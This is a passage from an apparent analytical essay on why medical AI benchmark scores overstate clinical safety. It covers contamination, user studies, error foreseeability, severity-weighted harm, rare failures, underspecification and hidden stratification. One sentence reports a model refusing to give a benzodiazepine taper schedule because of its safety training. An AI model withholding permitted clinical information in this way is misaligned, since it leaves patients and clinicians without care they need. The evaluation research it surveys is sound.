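The paper's test of format is weaker. Shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, which the paper attributes to shortcuts. With images, shuffling raised accuracy from 66.3% to 70.9%, which the paper attributes partly to chance. The test had 175 questions, so these changes amount to ten and eight answers, and chance could explain a good part of both.

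If a model can answer a question correctly without the image, its correct answer with the image is weak evidence that it read the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on the image-dependent questions, but that may include many it would have answered correctly without looking. In a clinic, the model has no list of options to narrow its guesses, so it can lose the accuracy it gained by guessing.

The scoring also favors guessing, because accuracy counts a refusal as an error. Without images, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, which is what a clinician would want. It was the most cautious model and had the lowest score, 3.4%. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", the honest choice without an image, GPT-5's accuracy rose by five points. It seems to have treated "Unknown" as another option to rule out.

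### Questions the model may have seen

Gu and colleagues think some models may also have memorized some of the questions from their training data, which can inflate their scores. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions but had memorized 300 of them. It answered 600 of the other 700 correctly, so its error rate on new questions is about 14%, not 10%. The higher rate is more relevant to the clinic because new patients resemble new questions.

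In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the developers of 56 medical benchmarks guard against this and other problems. They created a checklist, MedCheck, with 46 criteria for designing, building, validating and maintaining a medical benchmark. A language model proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics reviewed and corrected the scores.

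An audit of 56 benchmarks found that 49 of them, or 88%, did not address contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. Benchmark developers can't inspect a closed model's training data, but they can put a unique string of characters in the test files so that AI companies can find and exclude them, or use only cases written after the model's training ended. The audit also found that 50 benchmarks did not test robustness, or whether small changes to the input change the answer, and 51 did not test how a model handles uncertainty. Only 21 used highly realistic clinical scenarios.

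Chen and colleagues call the result a "crisis" of data integrity, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their audit covers what developers did and documented, but it doesn't measure how many questions any model has memorized. A benchmark without precautions against contamination may still give roughly the right score, but a buyer can't tell how much contamination has raised the score, and so can't correct for it.

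Contamination also can't fully explain why good scores fail to carry over. In the largest study of this gap, doctors wrote new cases, and the models still did extremely well on them. Performance fell only when members of the public became involved.

### From complete cases to real conversations

An exam question gives the model all the information it needs at once. In an early test of models without that advantage, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) compared models' results on licensing exams with their diagnoses of patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of real hospital records. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that performance fell by up to 15% on the real cases, which they attribute to the incomplete and changing information that doctors work with. The models tested are long out of date,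 so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that the gap appears even when no patient or doctor is using the model.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with members of the public using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as pneumonia, gallstones and bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each group gave 600 responses.

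When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

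Some of the loss happened because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

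The rest of the loss came after the model answered. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Roughly half of those correct suggestions did not appear in the participants' final answers.

This is a kind of failure that the earlier formula, N × e × (1 − c), leaves out. It counts the model's errors that get past a reviewer, but it assumes that every correct output stays correct. If users discard or misunderstand a share d of the correct outputs, they add another

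N × (1 − e) × d

wrong results. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients and a 5% error rate, 100 errors got past the reviewer. If users also lost 10% of the correct outputs, that would add 950 wrong results, and the benchmark score gives no hint of them.

MedQA scores also failed to predict how well people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded on the matching scenario.

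### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used the data from this study to work out why a model that is right 95% of the time leads to right answers from only 34% of its users. They changed one condition of the test at a time:

| What the models faced | Share naming a relevant condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The full case, written by doctors | 95% | |
| One message written by a member of the public | 83% | −12 points |
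| A conversation with a member of the public | 64% | −19 points |
| The user's own final answer | 34% | −30 points |

The first two differences are called task assumptions because researchers can test them with conversation data alone. The last difference reflects outcome assumptions, which concern what people do after reading the model's reply. On this reading, each kind accounts for about half of the gap.

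Raman and colleagues point out that the first two shares depend on the order of the steps. Suppose they had introduced conversation first, while keeping the doctors' complete descriptions. The model would already have had all the facts, so accuracy might have fallen only to 92%. Switching to messages from the public would then have lowered it to 64%. The 31-point drop would have split into 3 and 28 points instead of 19 and 12, and a developer would have drawn a different conclusion about what to fix first.

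Raman and colleagues add that the other two changes total 31 points regardless of order, which is true only if the user's decision comes last. If the public had first read the models' replies to the doctors' descriptions, and 60% had named a relevant condition, the user's decision would account for 35 points and the other two changes for 26. The even split is one reasonable way to divide the gap, and they present their numbers as an illustration that may not apply elsewhere.

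The 64% is also uncertain. Bean and colleagues' own counts of conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition average about 69%. With that figure, the drop would be 14 points in the move to conversation and about 35 in the last step.

A bigger problem is that nobody measured the last 30 points directly. They are what remains after subtracting the other two shares, so they include every difference that the first two steps missed. In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, Raman and colleagues attribute all 30 points to whether patients follow the model's advice. Their example is a patient who dismisses a correct diagnosis of appendicitis.

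The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. The participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list. If they had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their picks would have been right. Many participants therefore probably couldn't tell which suggestion was good, rather than rejecting good advice.

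The scoring makes this look worse than it was. A conversation counted as a success for the model if any of its suggestions matched the doctors' list, so a longer list had more chances to match. The same rule applied to people, but they gave shorter lists. A benchmark could instead score the model's leading suggestion from the transcripts alone, and some of the 30 points would then move to the part that better tests can detect.

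The decomposition also covers only the naming of conditions. Choosing what to do matters more to someone with a dangerous headache, and accuracy on that choice fell from 56% in the direct test to 44%. Here the direct test had already revealed a problem, since the models chose the wrong action in nearly half of the scenarios even when given all the facts.

The users were also lay people acting out written scenarios for £2.25. A doctor would give the model a fuller history and choose better among its suggestions, so both the 12 points and the 30 would probably be smaller, though this study can't show by how much. But professional training evidently doesn't guarantee that good advice leads to good decisions. Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who used a language model when deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The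 model led them to reconsider their decisions, and they rated the notes written with its help more favorably, but they got no better at testing the right patients.

### How much better benchmarks can fix

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these criticisms apply only to bad benchmarks. Developers can use real notes if exam questions are too tidy, and remove the answer options if models guess from them. By Raman and colleagues' own figures, tests that use real patients' messages and full conversations would reveal about half of the gap before deployment.

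Some newer benchmarks test more of what the clinic needs. HealthBench scores replies within conversations, and Chen and colleagues recommend interactive benchmarks such as MediQ and AgentClinic, in which the model has to ask for missing information. BRIDGE, a benchmark from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models that score around 92 on medical exams reach only 44.8% on BRIDGE. The tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure a decline in a single ability. But the BRIDGE score is much less likely to lead a hospital to overestimate a model.

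The models have also improved. GPT-4o, one of the three in Bean and colleagues' study, dates from 2024. In Gu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 beat it by 14 points on NEJM questions and 17 on JAMA questions, and stayed ahead when they swapped the images. They conclude that the gains across generations are real but modest. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so even GPT-5 is no longer a good guide to what current models can do.

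This is a good reply to anyone who thinks benchmarks are useless, but it is weaker support for predicting that the gap will close. The models in Bean and colleagues' study already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the facts, so more medical knowledge could have added at most five percentage points. To improve on that study's results with users, a newer model would have to ask better questions and make clear which of its suggestions matters most. Current models may well do both, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users. Someone would have to repeat the study to find out.

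Using a language model as the patient would make such a repeat cheap, but when Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patients did not behave like real ones. Across 300 conversations, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also showed no relationship to which scenarios people found hard. They were too consistent, with 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ending in either the right action every time or the wrong one every time. A better simulator might match people more closely, but its developers would need data from real users to show that it did.

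A benchmark can replay a patient's first message from a recorded conversation to a new model, but if the model asks a different question from the one in the recording, the patient's answer isn't there. Developers can either score the model's next reply, as HealthBench does, or have a simulator continue the conversation, with the problems just described.

Raman and colleagues say no benchmark can close the outcome part of the gap, which is the last 30 points in their example. This part includes whether people act correctly on what the model tells them, and whether a test's measure, such as a clinician's good opinion of a note, goes with better health. The researchers argue that only behavioral experiments or randomized trials can settle these questions.

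That claim is right about tests that run without people, but it needs some qualification for tests that include them. Bean and colleagues' study used a fixed set of cases with agreed answers, and a company could repeat its ten scenarios with new participants for every new model. This would show how often people reach the right answer with the model's help. It would cost much more than running MedQA, and it wouldn't show what the same people would do with their own symptoms, or what a clinician would do with the same advice.

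## How can two equally accurate models differ in safety?

Two models can make the same number of errors on a benchmark while one is much safer, because their errors occur in different cases or do different amounts of harm. A hospital could therefore learn too little about safety from the score, even if it built the benchmark from its own patients, with no leaked questions and no answer options to guess from.

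### Errors a clinician can see coming

Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are visibly poor, perhaps because the patient moved. Model A is wrong on 41% of the poor images and 1% of the clear ones. Model B is wrong on 5% of each. Both make 500 errors, so both are 95% accurate. A clinician has time to review 1,000 images, picks the poor ones, and catches 90% of the errors there. This leaves 131 uncaught errors from Model A and 455 from Model B.

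| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 1,000 poor images | 410 | 50 |
| Errors on 9,000 clear images | 90 | 450 |
| All errors | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the clinician catches | 369 | 45 |
| Errors left | 131 | 455 |

For model B, reviewing any other 1,000 images would on average give the same result. To get B down to 131 errors, the clinician would have to review 8,200 images, or B's developers would have to cut its error rate to about 1.4%. In this hospital, then, a 95% accurate model with foreseeable errors (those made likely by something the clinician can see beforehand) is as safe as a 98.6% accurate model whose errors are not foreseeable.

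In the earlier formula for errors that get through, N × e × (1 − c), c is the share of errors the clinician catches. It is 74% for A and 9% for B. The same clinician reviewed the same number of images with the same skill for both models, so c depends on the model as well as the reviewer.

A 90% catch rate is generous, since a blurred image is hard for the clinician to read too. But if the clinician caught only half of A's errors on the poor images, A would still leave only 295 errors, and it would leave fewer than B at any catch rate above 11% on those images. The hospital can also retake a poor image. However, A has this advantage only if somebody knows to review the poor images. If the clinician reviewed 1,000 images at random, A would also leave about 455 errors.

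### How much the visible features explain

A standard formula from statistics separates the part of a model's errors that a clinician could anticipate from the rest:

Var(E) = Var(E[E|Z]) + E[Var(E|Z)]

E on its own is 1 if the model is wrong on a case and 0 if it is right, while E[…] means an average. Z is what the clinician can see beforehand, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread.

The left side is the total uncertainty about whether the model is wrong on a given case. It depends only on accuracy, so it is the same for both models. At a 5% error rate, it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

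The first term on the right measures how much the error rate differs between groups of cases that the clinician can tell apart. Model A's error rate is 41% on a tenth of the images and 1% on the rest, an average of 5%, so the term is 0.1 × 0.36² + 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.0144, or about 30% of the total. Model B has the same error rate in both groups, so its first term is zero.

The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the clinician has looked at the image quality. It is 0.0331 for A, or about 70% of the total, and all of the total for B.

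Visible features explain only 30% of the variance for A, yet the clinician catches 74% of its errors. The variance share measures how well image quality predicts whether A is right on each image. Image quality is a rather weak predictor because A is right on most of the poor images too. But to choose which images to review in an hour, the clinician only needs to know where errors are common, and 82% of A's errors are in a tenth of the images. A hospital shouldn't read the variance share as the share of errors that review can catch.

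The split also depends on who reviews the images and what the software displays. Suppose most of B's errors came from one old scanner, and the software didn't show which scanner took each image. If the hospital added the scanner's name to the screen, part of the variance would move from the second term to the first, and B would become easier to supervise without any change to the model. Clinicians can't supervise a model this way when nobody knows what causes its errors.

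### Can people learn where a model fails?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn from experience when to distrust a model. They called the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They expected people to learn a boundary more easily if it was simple to describe and if it cleanly separated errors from correct outputs.

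The researchers hired online workers, 25 for each version of the task, to play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colors went past, and an AI system called Marvin advised whether each was defective. A worker who accepted the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but paid nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could learn when to accept Marvin's advice but not how to judge the objects themselves.

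Workers earned more when all the model's errors fell on one combination of two features, such as small circles, than when they fell on two such combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. One worker first learned to override the model's advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only later worked out that color made no difference. Most of that worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

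In some versions, Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and never wrong on the others. This was harder for workers than when Marvin was wrong on every object that fit, but the share making the best choice still rose to 100% as the game went on. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of the others, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

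That last result is probably somewhat overstated. On the objects outside the pattern, accepting the advice earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a worker who always pressed the button lost very little. Some workers may have understood the pattern and decided that the risk wasn't worth a cent. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out people who weren't trying, but some of those workers may have tried and failed to learn.

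This game is very different from a clinic. Clinicians have an advantage over the workers because they can guess from the start that a blurred image is risky. But the workers learned the outcome of every decision immediately and had a button that always gave the right answer. A doctor using the ECG models gets no such immediate feedback on the patients the model clears, and no one can look up whether a patient will develop sepsis next week. On tasks they can't check, clinicians will probably learn a model's error boundary more slowly than the workers did, if at all, and would have to rely on someone else to measure it and tell them.

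*Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper from July 2026, notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

What clinicians have learned about when to trust a model can also go out of date when the model is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports that an update that makes a model more accurate can make the people using it perform worse, if it introduces errors on cases the old version got right. In the example above, suppose an update cuts model A's errors from 500 to 300, raising its accuracy from 95% to 97%, but spreads the errors evenly over all images. A clinician who still reviews only the poor images would now catch 27 errors and miss 273, compared with 131 missed before the update.

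### Counting harm instead of errors

So far every error has counted the same, but a missed cancer is far worse than a missed wart. The usual way to include severity is to estimate the expected harm per case by multiplying the probability of each kind of error by the harm it does, then adding the results.

This can reverse the comparison between A and B. Very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, which tends to produce poorer images, so an error on a poor image may do more harm than one on a clear image. After the clinician has reviewed the poor images, A leaves 41 errors on them and 90 on the clear ones, while B leaves 5 and 450. If an error on a clear image counts as one unit of harm and an error on a poor image does ten times as much, both models cause 500 units. If it does 24 times as much, A causes 1,074 units and B causes 570. A is then more dangerous,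 even though its errors are foreseeable, because more of its remaining errors affect the patients they harm most.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that weights errors by severity. They began with 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, changed details to protect the patients, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark severe harm, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

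In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's response as the weaker one, but both are fluent and detailed, and a doctor without specialist knowledge could easily find either convincing.

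The current version of the study, from mid-2026, tests 20 language models and four clinical tools that draw on medical sources. The systems made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A control that recommended no action made severe errors in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems, but it would have received a perfect score on a test that penalized only harmful advice.

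Omissions are also the errors a reviewer is least likely to notice, as with the summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy. The severe errors in this study probably belong mostly to the second term of the variance formula, because a generalist could not tell from the screen which answers are incomplete.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, compared the safety scores of 31 models with their scores on other tests. Safety correlated at 0.61 with a test of graduate-level science questions and at 0.64 with a ranking based on users' votes. The higher correlation accounts for only about 41% of the variance in safety. The correlation with MedQA was not statistically significant. This is fairly direct evidence that a hospital can't use exam scores to rank models by the harm they might do, though it doesn't prove that the scores are unrelated to safety.

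Wu and colleagues caution that their harm rates are indicators for this set of cases, which were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and don't estimate how often real patients would come to harm. A language model does the scoring. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but it often marks an action as omitted when the reply only implies it. The list of actions also offers more chances for severe omissions than for severe bad advice. In the first version, omissions made up 64% of the severe errors of a control that recommended actions at random, compared with 77% for the models, so the models do tend towards omission, but less than the headline figure suggests.

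The weights are more arbitrary than they look. The researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because nearby weights gave nearly the same ranking of models. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a leaderboard, but no patient data show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. A hospital that thinks it is as bad as 200 could reasonably prefer a different model.

The study also included a randomized experiment in which 101 physicians wrote management plans, some with the help of GPT-5.4. Those with the AI's help wrote better plans but left out many appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's. The doctors and the model evidently made different mistakes, and we can't tell from a model's accuracy alone whether its mistakes overlap with those of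 the people using it.

### Other attempts to score severity

Several later projects also score severity, but none replicates these findings. *IatroBench* (2026) scores each reply separately for omission and commission and gives more weight to more urgent scenarios. It also records whether a model left something out because of its safety training. For example, a model may warn against suddenly stopping benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, but refuse to give a schedule for reducing the dose. The paper's claim that all current AI safety benchmarks measure only commission overlooks the work of Wu and colleagues.

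*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models to rate the answers of one small model, Ministral-14B, for seven kinds of harm. The jury flagged 13.4% of its answers to MedQA questions as critical, but only 2.9% of those to questions about research abstracts. No physician checked these verdicts, and Ministral-14B was one of the five jurors. The instructions told jurors that scores up to 0.5 were acceptable, but the analysis counted scores of 0.4 or higher as critical. The paper acknowledges that the critical example it describes in detail may be a false alarm. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how harm relates to accuracy.

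*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) contains 44 invented cases, with errors graded from 1, for awkward wording, to 5, for advice that gives false reassurance or delays emergency care. One clinician reviewed all the cases, and the paper reports no model results. The cases are useful examples of dangerous errors, but a buyer can't yet use them to judge a particular model.

### Failures too rare for the test to find

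The worst errors may also be too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of p and the test has n independent cases. The chance that the test shows no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e ≈ 2.718. Taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

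If a model shows none of these failures in 300 test cases, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, so a hospital that uses it on 10,000 patients could still see up to about 100 failures. With 3,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.1%, or up to about 10 failures. That is still a lot if each failure could kill someone. To lower the limit to one in 10,000 patients, the hospital would need 30,000 clean cases.

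Two models can both complete a test without a fatal error even if one makes such errors ten times as often as the other. If their fatal error rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the first has a 74% chance of getting through 300 cases without a fatal error, and the second has a 97% chance. A test of that size would usually show no difference between them.

The rule also requires test cases to be independent, and often they aren't. Wu and colleagues expanded their 100 cases to 1,100 by adding ten variants of each, with details changed that shouldn't affect the advice. A model that handles one variant well tends to handle the others well too. The correlation between results within a case was 0.5 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that the variants add no information. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which makes the 1,100 items equivalent to about 116 to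 183 independent ones. For a model that made no severe errors on any of them, the simple rule would give a limit of 0.27%, but a more realistic limit would be 1.6% to 2.6%.

The test must also detect failures when they occur. If the reference standard reveals only half of them, 3,000 clean cases provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would with a perfect standard, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. This is a serious problem for tasks like the ECG screening, where most patients the model clears never have a scan. If developers find a failure, fix it and run the same cases again, a clean result is much weaker evidence than it would have been the first time, because they have adjusted the model to pass those cases.

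Finally, the mix of patients must match the mix of test cases. Suppose a model makes no serious errors on 3,000 images, of which 300 are poor. The limit is 0.1% for the whole set but 1% for poor images, because the test included only 300 of them. The 0.1% limit doesn't apply to a clinic where half the images are poor. If the clinic sees a kind of patient who wasn't in the test, n for that kind is zero and the rule gives no limit.

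## Why does performance vary in ways nobody can explain?

A clinic can plan around a model that fails on blurred images. Planning is much harder when a model's error rate varies from case to case and nothing observable beforehand explains why. This unexplained variability is the second term of the variance formula. Its size depends on what people know, and in the earlier example it shrank once the software displayed the scanner's name. More information would probably explain some of the variation in medical AI too, but some may remain however much people learn.

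### Between runs of the same model

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice and is 90% accurate both times. If it gets the same 100 questions wrong each time, the two runs never disagree in correctness. If the errors are independent, exactly one run is right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the questions. More generally, the share of disagreements is

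2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

where p is the accuracy and r is the correlation between the runs, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

If the errors were independent, a hospital could fix much of the problem by asking the model three times and taking the majority answer, because two or more of the three would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the model repeats the same errors.

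Recent measurements suggest that current models mostly repeat their errors when asked the same question again. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the same 200 radiology questions to eight models, in most cases 20 times each, and took each model's majority answer. With no supporting material, average accuracy rose from 79.3% for a single answer to 80.0% for the majority answer. If the errors had been independent, majority accuracy would have been close to 100%. Errors that could seriously harm a patient fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%, and no overall rate changed by more than a percentage point in any of the three setups tested.

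The single answers came from a setting that always picks the most likely word, so this isn't quite a comparison of one random answer with 20. But the individual answers were stable too. On a scale where 100 means every repetition gives the same option, all 34 models in the study averaged 92.9, and 87.8 even on the potentially harmful wrong answers.

Performance also varies with the wording or layout of a question. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffled the answer options of 100 MedQA questions for four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For three of the four, accuracy changed by at most five points. However, accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, for example if four right answers become wrong and four wrong ones become right.

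The reworded variants in the NOHARM benchmark give a better idea of how often this happens. With correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between variants, a 90% accurate model would get one version of a case right and another wrong about 3% to 9% of the time.

In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, employees of the company John Snow Labs, report that errors on equity-related tasks rose by 10–20% when they changed the patient's demographic details. Their reviewers found models changing a recommendation with no clinical reason, but they don't report how often.

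Run-to-run variation is the easiest kind to study because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times. Developers can remove most of it by making the model always choose the most likely word. That makes the answer repeatable but no more likely to be right, and rewording the question slightly may still change it.

### Between models that score the same

Two models with the same test score can behave very differently on new cases, even if their developers built them the same way from the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out test data.

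Different models can fit the same data equally well, just as x + y = 10 is satisfied by 3 and 7 or by 5 and 5. Suppose that in one collection of eye photographs, diseased eyes nearly always show both tiny bleeds and a slightly darker background. A model that relies on the bleeds will get the same score as one that relies on the background. A new camera that brightens the background would make only the second model fail, but the developers cannot tell from the collection which model they have.

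With underspecification, retraining gives a model with different faults, whereas with ordinary shortcut learning, retraining gives another model with the same fault because the shortcut improves its score. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so any model trained to score as high as possible would tend to use them.

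D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training each model several times from different random starting numbers and comparing the copies under new conditions. The copies of the eye-photograph and skin-condition models differed only in those numbers, while the kidney models also varied across three types of neural network.

- **Eye photographs.** Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease had similar scores on the standard test. On 287 photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data, their AUCs were more spread out, and the difference was larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types and clearly different calibration on the new one.
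- **Skin conditions.** Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions differed more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. For one fairly dark skin type, chance alone would rarely have produced so much variation (p = 0.03). The researchers checked four skin types, though, so one result at that level is weak evidence, and they call it exploratory.
- **Kidney injury.** Fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury from the records of American veterans. They scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and by much more for some models than for others.

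The timing of blood tests may explain the kidney example. Most patients in these hospitals had a routine blood test in the morning, and those who needed closer monitoring had extra tests at other times, so a test at 3 a.m. suggests that someone was already worried about the patient. Two models that differed only in their random starting numbers relied on such clues to different degrees. When the researchers altered the records, both models changed some of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

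These models are old and much smaller than today's language models, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over. The problem itself likely remains, because a larger model has even more ways to fit the same data. The researchers point out that the problem may be larger than they measured, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the random starting numbers.

More data can resolve a particular case of underspecification. Developers could test the ten copies on photographs from the new camera to see which to use, but they would have to think of the camera first. D'Amour and colleagues also found that doing well on one such test is often a poor predictor of doing well on another. They warn that a result applies only to the trained model that produced it. A hospital that has tested a model on its own cameras would therefore need to repeat the test after the vendor retrains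 it, even if the benchmark score hasn't changed.

Language models from different companies differ in far more than their random starting numbers, so their worst scores can differ even when their average scores are similar. In the tests by Feier and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 over 690 difficult scenarios, but GPT-5's lowest score was 0.53 and Claude's was 0. Each minimum may come from a single scenario, however, and asking the model again might have changed it.

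### Between patients with the same diagnosis

A single trained model can also fail on some patients much more often than on others with the same label. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, describe a model and a group of doctors who each detect 95% of cancers. Most of the cancers are slow-growing, but 5% belong to an aggressive type that looks different on the scan and kills quickly if treatment is late. Doctors learn to watch for the aggressive type, whereas the model learned only "cancer" or "no cancer" and saw few examples of it. With invented numbers for 1,000 cancers, the results might be:

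| | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive cancers missed, out of 50 | 1 | 30 |
| Other cancers missed, out of 950 | 49 | 20 |
| All cancers missed | 50 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |

The aggressive cancers are a hidden subgroup, a group of cases that have a different error rate but aren't labeled separately in the test data. The model misses 60% of them and about 2% of the other cancers, but its overall sensitivity shows neither figure.

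*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important groups. One of its models was built to detect pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on the image. The model's AUC was over 15% lower for patients without a drain than for those with one. Most patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so the model performed worse on the patients for whom an alert would be most useful.

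Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon found that a model is likely to do badly on a subgroup that is rare, has unreliable labels in the training data, or looks a lot like a different class. They suggest that medical societies list the subgroups for each task and that regulators require separate results for the dangerous ones on which models are likely to do badly. This wouldn't require new technology, and it would let people foresee many errors that now show up as unexplained variation.

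Enough cases of the aggressive cancer are hard to find. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within five percentage points, a developer needs around 73 cases. If that type makes up 5% of cancers, a random sample would need 1,460 cancers, and if 1% of people screened have cancer, that means 146,000 people. Developers need far fewer people if they deliberately collect cases of the rare type, as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend, but they can do this only if they know that it exists and can recognize it.

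Developers often can't explain why a model's performance varies. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures in medical imaging don't always correlate with the information developers have about each image. A developer with records of age, sex and scanner can compare error rates across those groups, but may find no difference because the failures depend on something else.

Experts can look through the errors for patterns, which is how the researchers found the chest drain problem. Software can also group similar images automatically, and in the 2019 work a simple grouping method revealed important subgroups on some tasks but not others. Both methods need a reference standard to identify the errors first, so neither helps much with patients whom an ECG model has cleared and nobody has scanned. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon accept that subgroups contain smaller subgroups and that some will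 always escape testing.

### Between hospitals

Epic's sepsis model shows how much performance can differ between sites. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation, an independent test on patients whose data weren't used to develop the model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in two county emergency departments. These were among several validations that found the model poorly calibrated and poor at ranking patients by risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range of AUCs in such studies as 0.47 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model ranked patients no better than chance in one setting and fairly well in another.

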